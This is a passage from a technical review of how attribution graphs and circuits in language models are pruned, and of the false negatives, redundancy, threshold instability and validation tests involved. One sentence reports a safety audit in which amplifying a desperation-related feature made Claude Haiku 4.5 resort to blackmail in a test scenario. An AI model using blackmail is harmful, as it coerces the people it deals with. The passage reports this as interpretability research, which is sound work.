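On a prompt about Arthur and Ruby, one Llama feature activates on the "and" between the names. Pruning the circuit from 100 features to 50 removes this feature, so the smaller circuit loses part of the sentence's grammar. In another case, FAP-Synergy kept a feature for tokens beginning with J that would otherwise have been pruned. This feature had positive synergy with a feature for given names (0.156) and negative synergy with one for "Jacob" (−0.375), which seems to carry overlapping information. Neither case shows that the feature decided an answer.

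In GPT-2 small, S-inhibition heads stop the heads that copy names from copying the giver's name, so the model answers "Mary" instead of "John". Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) found in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* that edge attribution patching does not recover all of these S-inhibition heads when it keeps about 6% of the edges. They attribute this to the heads working together, which gives each one a low individual score.

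Their solution combines attribution patching with edge pruning, a method that Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, introduced in 2024. Edge pruning gives every edge a number $z$ between 0 and 1 and feeds the receiving component the mixture

$$z\,y_{\text{clean}} + (1-z)\,y_{\text{corrupted}} .$$

Edge pruning trains all these numbers together to preserve the model's output with as few edges as possible. It can therefore keep an edge for its combined effect with other edges, which scoring each edge separately misses. Gu and colleagues first use attribution patching with a very low threshold to discard the least promising edges, then run edge pruning on the rest.

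| Method | Accuracy against the hand-made circuit | Logit difference | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 0.698 | 3.13 | 4 |
| Edge pruning | 0.772 | 3.48 | 2,921 |
| Hybrid | 0.759 | 3.42 | 1,579 |

The hybrid circuit keeps the S-inhibition heads, which are 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 (layer first, then head). This shows that a strict cut on attribution scores can lose known parts of a circuit, though the evidence comes from one task in one small model. The explanation is less certain. Four heads with the same job look more like an adder or OR structure than an AND. S-inhibition heads also work by changing where other heads attend, so the gradient errors that lowered L4H11's score could have lowered theirs too. Gu and colleagues did not test these explanations against each other.

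### Redundant features and backups

Patching corrupted values into the clean run one at a time misses both inputs to an OR structure, and so does a gradient at the clean values. Chen, Yang and colleagues point out that a greedy search such as ACDC does slightly better. It removes the first input without any loss but then can't remove the second, so the order of the search determines which one it keeps.

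Training all the edges together doesn't solve this. The smallest circuit that reproduces the output needs every input to an AND structure but only one input to an OR structure, so edge pruning tends to discard the other OR inputs. Chen, Yang and colleagues found signs in GPT-2 small that the choice of which input to keep is arbitrary, by repeating each method with different random seeds. For 1,000-edge circuits on the name task, edge pruning's circuits differed from one another by about 90 more edges than when the method patched in both directions. The increase was 22 edges for ACDC and 5 for edge attribution patching, which misses redundant edges more consistently.

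To address this, they run each search in both directions. Edges that matter only when patching corrupted values into the clean run are classified as AND, those that matter only in the other direction as OR, and those that matter in both as adders. On the name task, OR edges into a component came almost exclusively from heads with the same function, while AND edges typically came from heads with different functions. This fits the idea that OR structures link a main path to its backups. An adder edge can be misclassified as AND or OR if one search keeps more edges than the other.

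Removing the two-directional circuit from GPT-2 small hurt task performance more than removing a standard circuit of the same size, and the gap was largest for edge attribution patching. The standard circuits had therefore left out backup parts that could keep the behaviour going. But the two kinds of circuit reproduced the full model's output about equally well. Testing a circuit on its own can't reveal missing backups, because the circuit works without them.

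If two redundant inputs are both active, an attribution graph shows edges from both, even though neither is necessary. But it omits a backup that is inactive on the original prompt and activates only when the main feature fails. Suppose the target leads by 3 and the main feature contributes 4 to that lead. Removing the feature should leave −1 and reverse the choice. But if its absence activates a backup that contributes 3.5, the target still leads by 2.5. Because the graph has no node for the backup, the main feature looks decisive when it isn't.

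The backup heads in GPT-2 small have been shown to compensate in this way, but it is unknown how often inactive backup features mislead readers of attribution graphs.

### Many small contributions

A behaviour can also depend on many features that each contribute very little. Suppose a target logit receives 6 from one feature and 0.1 from each of 40 others, for a total of 10, while a rival logit has 9. Removing one small feature lowers the target to 9.9, which is still above the rival. Removing all 40 lowers it to 6, and the rival becomes the top output. Ignoring prompt tokens, an 80% threshold keeps the large feature and 20 of the small ones, for a total of 8, which is not enough to put the target above the rival. Because the small features are tied, the choice of which 20 to keep is arbitrary.

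The PIE experiments are good evidence that features like these matter collectively. Chen, He and Mesgarani ranked features with FAP and also by patching them one at a time. On average, patching had any effect for only about 255 of 4,188 active feature occurrences in Llama and 185 of 5,190 in Gemma. Chen et al. attribute this to redundancy and compensation between features, but many of the others probably had no effect simply because they were irrelevant or equally active on both prompts.

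The comparison at 800 features is more informative. The set chosen by single patching includes nearly all the features with an individual effect and fills the rest more or less at random. Its KL divergence was 1.13 in Llama, against 0.22 for the features that FAP chose. In Gemma it was 0.64 against 0.15. FAP's advantage must have come from features that showed no effect when patched alone, since the other set already contained nearly all the others. The experiment can't distinguish redundant features from ones whose individual effects were too small to register.

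The transcoder itself can split a concept across many features, each with little influence. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. The features also became more specific as the transcoder got larger. If a larger transcoder splits a feature with an influence of 0.2 into ten equal parts, each part has an influence of 0.02 and may fall below the cutoff, although the model hasn't changed. Friedman and Song likewise found that patching one feature rarely changes a logit much, because several features share each concept.

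Researchers partly compensate by grouping related features by hand. But grouping usually happens after pruning, so it can't restore the parts that pruning removed.

Small contributions can also receive too much credit. Edge attribution patching often adds up an edge's scores over all token positions. In an example from Haklay and colleagues, an edge that scores 2 at one position ranks below edges that score 1.5 at each of two positions. On the name task in GPT-2 small, ranking edges by their largest score at any position instead of the sum replaced 17.5% of the edges in the top 1%. Repeating the same ranking on different subsets of the data replaced only 3.6%.

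### Opposing contributions

Adding an edge's scores over positions can also hide its importance, because scores with opposite signs cancel. An edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another totals zero. Haklay and colleagues compared rankings with and without this cancellation and found that 17.1% of the top 1% of edges differed, compared with 3.9% between subsets of the data. Scoring each position separately avoids the problem, and on the task of predicting a later year it gave circuits with similar faithfulness and orders of magnitude fewer edges. The effect is well demonstrated, though mainly for attribution patching on templated prompts.

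Attribution graphs have a separate node for each position and take absolute values before computing influence, so opposing contributions don't cancel. Large contributions that nearly offset each other can therefore reduce a smaller one's share of the influence, even when the smaller one decides the output. Suppose the difference between two logits receives +10 from one feature, −10.5 from another and +1 from a third. The first logit leads by 0.5, and removing the third feature would put the second ahead. But the absolute values add up to 21.5, so the third feature has less than 5% of the influence. A contrastive target doesn't fix this, because the example already uses the difference between the logits as its target.

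Pruning can also remove one side of an opposing pair. If a threshold keeps a contribution of +5 and deletes one of −4.5, the graph shows strong support for an answer that won by a small margin. Grouping can hide both sides, since edges of +5 and −5 from two features in the same group add up to zero. Both effects follow from the arithmetic, but the experiments above did not measure how common they are in attribution graphs.

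### The case for pruning anyway

Defenders of heavy pruning can argue that most weak nodes are noise and that nobody learns anything from a graph too large to read. The PIE results partly support this. In Gemma, 800 of about 5,190 active features were enough to recover 90% of the model's preference for the right name. Chen, He and Mesgarani also think that human understanding deteriorates once a circuit has 400 or more features, which is about when the choice of ranking method stops mattering. Ameisen and colleagues find even their pruned graphs slow and difficult to understand.

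The weaker features are also harder to describe. When Chen, He and Mesgarani kept 100 features instead of 50 on the documentation task in Llama, the average clarity score of the descriptions fell from 0.765 to 0.637. Many of the added features may have no simple meaning, and including them could make an explanation worse.

Their strongest claim, that the vast majority of active features are causally irrelevant, goes further than the evidence. Random selection from the active features needed about 4,000 of them to match the 100 that FAP chose, but a random selection reliably includes the most important features only when it includes nearly all the active ones. The result therefore shows that some features matter much more than others, but the others may still matter. In Llama, the KL divergence fell from 1.13 to 0.22 as the kept set grew from 100 to 800.

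The reply is a convincing reason not to keep every node, but it doesn't justify treating a low score as evidence that a particular node is noise. A somewhat higher threshold recovers much of what the model loses on average. In the example with F3, however, even 95% was not enough, so nodes like F3 need a different score.

### Features that never get a description

A researcher who prunes by hand can lower the threshold and look again, but automated pipelines usually prune before interpreting, so later steps receive only what was kept. In PIE, a language model describes each kept feature from 40 examples of text that activate it, and a second model helps score the description. This costs about 2.35 cents per feature. Describing every feature active on one Llama prompt would cost about $98, compared with at most $2.35 for the top 100.

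Running more prompts doesn't necessarily recover the features that the cutoff excludes. Across 2,000 prompts, PIE kept about 4,400 of the 524,288 features in the Llama transcoder. A feature that ranked 101st on every prompt, just below the cutoff, would never get a description, even if it helped decide every answer.

Later stages can't correct the omission. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* measures description quality only on kept features, so deleting a feature that is hard to describe can raise the average score. The KL divergence can show that something is missing, but not which feature. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* likewise only groups and labels features from an existing attribution graph.

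In *Skill Path*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) score whole paths because, they argue, removing edges or nodes one at a time ignores dependencies between components that work together. But they first reduce the model with ACDC, which tests components one at a time, so their method has the same difficulty and never scores a path that ACDC breaks.

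## Testing a pruned graph against the model

To check whether a graph describes the model accurately, a researcher has to change something inside the model and compare the result with the graph's prediction. Ameisen and colleagues did this for single features, pairs of features and the local replacement model as a whole, and found weaker agreement in the more demanding tests.

### Influence against ablation

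When Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature on 20 prompts, influence predicted the effects better than direct edges or activations. They measured each effect as a KL divergence and correlated its logarithm with the logarithm of each predictor. This correlation mainly tests whether influence predicts the order of magnitude of an effect.

A few badly ranked features would hardly lower such a correlation, even if they determine the output. In the earlier example with two competing tokens, removing F1, which has an influence of about 68%, gives a KL divergence of zero, while removing F3, which has an influence of about 5%, gives 0.12.

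One test ablated each feature and measured how much the activations of later features changed, as a fraction of their original values. This change had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.72 with the ablated feature's influence on the later one. In the three plotted examples, few pairs combined low influence with a large effect, which is good evidence against widespread false negatives between features. Because influence is unsigned, the comparison can't detect an edge with the wrong sign. It also can't include later features that were originally inactive, since a fractional change from zero is undefined.

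Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns at their original values in their perturbation experiments, so good agreement between the graph and the model is not evidence that freezing attention is harmless.

### Agreement fades with depth

A broader test applies the same perturbation to the original model and the local replacement model, then compares the changes in later activations. One layer after the perturbation, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent with two changes of equal length about 37 degrees apart, whose squared difference would be 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the squared length. So after one layer, the replacement model gets the size of the change roughly right and the direction somewhat wrong.

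Accuracy in direction declines gradually over further layers, but errors in size can become catastrophic, especially with larger transcoders. Per-layer transcoders gave similar results for direction. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their predictions are reasonably good a few layers after a perturbation and much worse many layers after it. The influence score doesn't account for this, since it adds long and short paths in the same way.

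### Confirmations that come nearly for free

Suppose a graph shows that feature A excites feature B, B excites C, and C raises the answer's logit. A researcher suppresses A in the real model, with attention frozen, and B weakens as predicted. This is weak evidence for the graph, because the edge from A to B was computed from the model's own weights and frozen attention patterns. The intervention acts through the same linear route, so B almost has to weaken. Checking whether C and the answer's logit also fall is a better test, because those changes pass through the real MLPs, which the transcoder only approximates.

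How much of a test this is depends on where the intervention stops. Ameisen and colleagues mostly use "constrained patching":

1. Choose a range of layers.
2. Compute the MLP outputs in that range once, with the feature's contribution altered.
3. Hold those outputs fixed and let the model recompute everything after the range.

Holding the outputs fixed prevents double counting. A cross-layer feature may write to layers 2 and 3, and in the real model part of the layer 3 output may result from the layer 2 output. If the outputs weren't fixed, adding the feature's change at both layers would count that part twice.

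The drawback is that knock-on effects can't occur inside the range. In the acronym example, the "Analytics" features act mostly through "say an acronym" features in layer 13 and later. The researchers therefore expected suppression to lose its effect as the range extended over those layers. If B is in the last layer of the range, its response is guaranteed. The alternative, "iterative patching", includes knock-on effects because it recomputes features inside the range. However, errors accumulate with each round of encoding and decoding.

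Most of the case studies passed tests of downstream effects, at least roughly. Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36+59 has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9+9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. The separation into paths was right, but it did not predict the exact answer.

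Ameisen and colleagues describe their validation as very coarse. They usually perturb several features together, check only the direction of the effect, and report the range of layers that gives the largest effect. Choosing the range after seeing the results tends to make the effect look stronger than choosing it in advance would.

A successful intervention also doesn't show that the graph was needed to choose which features to change. *DifFRACT* includes a control for this in an experiment on an image generator that tended to draw objects such as stop signs in red even when the prompt asked for another colour. The researchers suppressed a "red" feature together with three others and varied only how they chose the three. Suppressing features chosen from the attribution graph gave the requested colour in 82.1% of images, against 76.7% for features chosen only because they tended to be active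 at the same time as "red". The difference was not statistically significant. Suppressing the graph's features destroyed the object less often, in 13.8% of images against 21.7%.

### Steering beyond removal

Removing an important feature is often not enough to change the model's answer, so researchers have to multiply its activation by a negative number. If the feature originally contributed $c$ to a logit, multiplying its activation by $M$ reduces its direct contribution by $(1-M)c$. A factor of 0 removes the feature and reduces the contribution by $c$, a factor of −1 reduces it by $2c$, and a factor of −5 reduces it by $6c$.

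Suppose the model's answer leads by 3 and a feature contributes 2 of that lead. Removing the feature leaves a lead of 1, so the answer stays the same. Multiplying the feature's activation by −1 instead makes its contribution −2, so the answer trails by 1.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that they need such strong factors because their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. Constrained patching omits some of a feature's effects, and several similar features often share one role, so suppressing one leaves the others active. The effect of an intervention also depends on the size of the feature group. In the acronym example, the group for saying "D" as the first letter had six features, while the group for saying "A" as the second had one. Suppressing that single feature had a minor effect at a factor of −1 but a visible one at −5.

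Strong steering shows that a feature can change the output, but not that its original contribution decided the output. Only plain removal tests whether a path is decision-relevant. The colour experiment in *DifFRACT* steered by a factor of −80, a change 81 times as large as removal.

### Similar features with different effects

A clearly labelled feature may not have the effect its label suggests. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that are active when a model reads a question about the colour of grass. Both activate on text about green and promote related tokens. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other changed nothing.

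The difference was in the later features they connect to. The effective feature leads to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green", while the other leads to features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes. Suppressing this second feature did change the answer on a question about the hex value of green, from the code for green to the code for blue.

The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group and scored the position of the one that changed the answer from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so random ranking would average 0.5.

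| Information about each feature | Average position of the right feature |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its main downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were barely better than guessing. Downstream connections helped, but even the best result was far from reliable. To find these connections, the researchers weighted the links between features by how strongly the features activate together across many texts, so the links don't describe the particular prompt. Ten groups is a small sample, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the results as preliminary.

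This is a problem when researchers simplify pruned graphs into diagrams, because they label features by the texts that activate them and merge similar ones. A box labelled "green" could contain both features. It also matters in safety audits. Of several features related to desperation, only one made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test scenario when researchers amplified it. The others seemed to concern talking about desperation rather than acting on it.

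### How much the threshold changes the graph

Interventions can confirm parts of one pruned graph, but a different threshold would have produced another graph. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) measures this dependence by pruning a single attribution graph under many settings and giving each edge a stability score, the fraction of settings that keep it. Edges that survive every setting form the consensus circuit.

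If each looser setting keeps everything that a stricter one keeps, the consensus is just the graph from the strictest setting. Parekh therefore uses settings that are looser on one threshold and stricter on the other. For example, one setting uses 0.6 for nodes and 0.99 for edges, and another uses 0.9 for nodes and 0.95 for edges. The first keeps fewer nodes but more of their edges.

Across nine settings, the average Jaccard index between two pruned graphs was 0.33 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 on Llama-3.2-1B. This index is the number of edges the two graphs share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them, so two graphs of equal size with an index of 0.33 share about half their edges. Parekh chose the settings to differ, so graphs from two researchers who both stay close to the usual defaults should overlap more than this.

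A separate analysis by Parekh used three nested threshold settings, with the defaults in the middle. Only 625 edges, or 2.5% of the total, survived all three. About 6,200 more were "contingent", meaning that at least half of the settings, but not all, kept them. Because the settings are nested, these are the edges that the default keeps and the strictest setting deletes. Parekh reports that they held 45% of the total influence, but also that the 625 edges held 78% of the absolute edge weight. The two percentages can't be shares of the same total, so the 45% figure needs some caution. Still, the choice between two plausible thresholds evidently determines whether edges with a lot of the measured influence are kept.

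Parekh also tested the consensus by activation patching on 20 prompts. Parekh took the replacement values from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the logits moved towards that answer.

| Nodes patched | Average shift |
|---|---|
| All nodes kept by any setting | 34.2 |
| Consensus nodes | 19.4 |
| Same number of random nodes | 6.8 |
| Same number of nodes, matched on influence | 1.6 |

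The consensus nodes clearly matter, but they account for only 57% of the shift, so nodes that some settings discard supply much of the rest, alone or in combination. Oddly, nodes matched on influence did worse than random ones. If that result holds up, influence was a poor guide to causal effect on these prompts. An edge's stability wasn't a strong guide either, since its Spearman correlation with the effect of ablating the edge was only 0.29.

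The experiments cover short completions about capitals, arithmetic and trivia in models with one to two billion parameters. Parekh's main measure of coverage adds up absolute edge weights without running the model. On 13 of 50 Gemma prompts, the consensus edges scored no higher on this measure than an equal number of edges drawn at random from the pruned graphs.

Trying more pruning settings can't correct errors in the graph itself, because every setting prunes the same graph. An edge can be stable across settings because the graph consistently overstates it, and a path missing from the graph can't appear under any setting. A feature like F3, which ranks too low to survive even a 95% threshold, would look like noise.

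### Circuits that change with the prompts

Circuits from attribution patching have a further source of variation, because their scores are usually averages over a set of prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much an edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation was often close to half the mean with exact patching, and often exceeded the mean with edge attribution patching. Some of the variation is therefore in the edges' actual effects, and the gradient approximation adds more.

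They then ran EAP-IG, the version that averages gradients along a path, on many variants of the same data. The averages below cover GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's output differs from the full model's.

| Change to the data | Overlap between circuits | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts | 0.561 | 0.440 |
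| New prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Resampling draws prompts with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. This alone changed a substantial part of the circuit. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling exceeds 0.8.

Changing the method's settings had even larger effects. On the task of predicting a later year, two settings produced circuits of 28 and 10 edges in the instruction-tuned Llama model, with an overlap of 0.086, or three shared edges. Yet the circuits' outputs differed from the full model's about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts. Testing a circuit's output therefore can't tell us which of two such circuits is the better explanation. On the name task, the overlap was as low as 0.071, but the circuits had fewer than ten edges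 and failed on at least 69% of prompts, so their instability is less surprising.

Averaging over prompts can also hide a real cause. Kramár and colleagues found a few components with a significant effect on only one prompt, for example because they respond to a particular name. The average effect of such a component is small even when activation patching measures it exactly. A single-prompt attribution graph doesn't have this problem, but a researcher who generalises from one graph may wrongly conclude that such a component matters on other prompts.

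Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn resampling into a guarantee. Their method deletes each example from the dataset with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, runs a circuit-finding algorithm on what is left, and repeats this 1,000 times. If the algorithm includes a component in more than a fraction $\tau$ of the runs, the method certifies it as in. If the algorithm excludes it that often, the method certifies it as out. In all other cases the method abstains, and the final circuit omits the component. With 99.9% confidence, each certified decision stays the same under any combination of up to

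$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset. With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, the ratio is 1.17, so the guarantee covers one change. Raising $p_{\text{del}}$ to 0.9 would cover five, but the algorithm would then have only a tenth of the examples to work with in a typical run.

The method gave smaller circuits with the same accuracy when applied to EAP-IG on GPT-2 small. On the name task, it needed 12.9% of the edges to reach 100% accuracy, compared with 30% for ordinary EAP-IG. On the task of predicting a later year, the figures were 1% and 4%.

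The guarantee covers the algorithm's consistency, not whether its decisions are correct. If saturated attention gives an important edge a near-zero score on every prompt, the algorithm will exclude it every time, and the method will certify the false negative. The method can also certify the exclusion of an edge that matters on only a few prompts, or abstain on it.

A circuit can do well on the accuracy test by being right where the model is wrong. Such a circuit may be useful, but it doesn't explain the model's answer. In the paper's image experiments, the full model was right 7% of the time on one set of difficult photographs, while the certified circuits were right 94% of the time. Each circuit contained only the parts related to the correct class.

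### Testing what pruning removed

The stability methods mostly examine the components that pruning keeps, but a missed cause is among those it deleted. A more direct test is to remove all the deleted nodes from the model at once and see whether the output changes. In the example with F3, removing everything except F1 and F2 would put the rival ahead and reveal the loss. The test would also detect the loss of a large group of features that each contribute very little.

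Circuits can do badly on this kind of test. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes work that scored circuits of features after setting everything outside each circuit to its average value. The circuits that the researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

Passing the test is not conclusive, because opposing contributions among the deleted nodes can cancel and missing backups go unnoticed.

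A failed test doesn't identify the node responsible. Kramár and colleagues describe narrowing the search by patching blocks of nodes and then looking inside the blocks with large effects. If one node out of 4,096 is responsible, repeatedly halving the set finds it in 12 rounds. But if two nodes in a block have opposing effects, those effects can cancel and hide both nodes.

Their other approach patches random subsets and puts a statistical bound on what the search may have missed. Each run includes every node in the subset with probability $p$, patches the whole subset and records the effect. After many runs, the estimate for node $n$ is

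$$\hat I_{\text{SS}}(n) = \bar I_{\,n\text{ in}} - \bar I_{\,n\text{ out}},$$

the average effect of the subsets that contain $n$ minus the average effect of those that don't. If the effects of separate nodes simply add up, the contributions of all other nodes cancel on average, leaving the effect of $n$. Every run provides information about every node, so the number of runs needn't grow in proportion to the number of nodes.

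"AtP\*: An efficient and scalable method for localizing LLM behaviour to components" sets aside the top candidates from AtP\*, its repaired version of attribution patching, and uses a statistical test to bound the effects of the remaining nodes. The test assumes that a node's effect is at least $\theta$, rather than zero as is usual, and checks whether the data rule this out. The upper bound is the smallest $\theta$ that can be ruled out for every remaining node, so it is determined by the node with the weakest evidence against a large effect.

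A test in Pythia-12B used a shortlist of 1,024 nodes. On a single prompt pair, it found the largest false negative reasonably early. On a distribution of prompts with no large false negative, the bound kept tightening as samples grew, and it needed much less computation than patching the shortlist on every prompt pair.

Such a bound could rule out a large effect from any single node outside the shortlist, which influence scores don't do. Suppose the metric is the logit difference between the model's answer and its closest rival, and the answer leads by 0.5. A bound of 0.3 would mean that patching any one of those nodes can't put the rival ahead, while a bound of 0.8 would leave that possible. Kramár and colleagues applied the method to neurons and attention components, but the sampling doesn't depend on how the shortlist was chosen, so researchers could also use it on the features that pruning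 deletes from an attribution graph.

Even a tight bound can be wrong if the nodes' effects aren't additive. Suppose the output requires all of 20 nodes, so that patching any one of them lowers the metric by 1 and patching more has no further effect. With $p = 0.1$, for any given node, 86% of random subsets contain at least one of the other 19. Adding the node changes the metric only in the remaining 14%, so its estimated effect is about −0.14 instead of −1. A smaller $p$ reduces this bias, but each node then appears in fewer subsets, so the method needs more runs.

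The bound also covers only single nodes, so it can miss redundant ones. With $p = 0.1$, a random subset contains both members of a redundant pair in only 1% of runs, so each member gets a small estimate. The 40 small features from the earlier example would also satisfy a bound of 0.3, although together they determine the output.

The sampling gives no information about parts of the model that never enter a subset, or that have the same value on the clean and corrupted prompts. If the candidates are only the active features of an attribution graph, the bound doesn't apply to suppressed features, the computation that the error nodes stand in for, or the attention patterns that the graph holds fixed.
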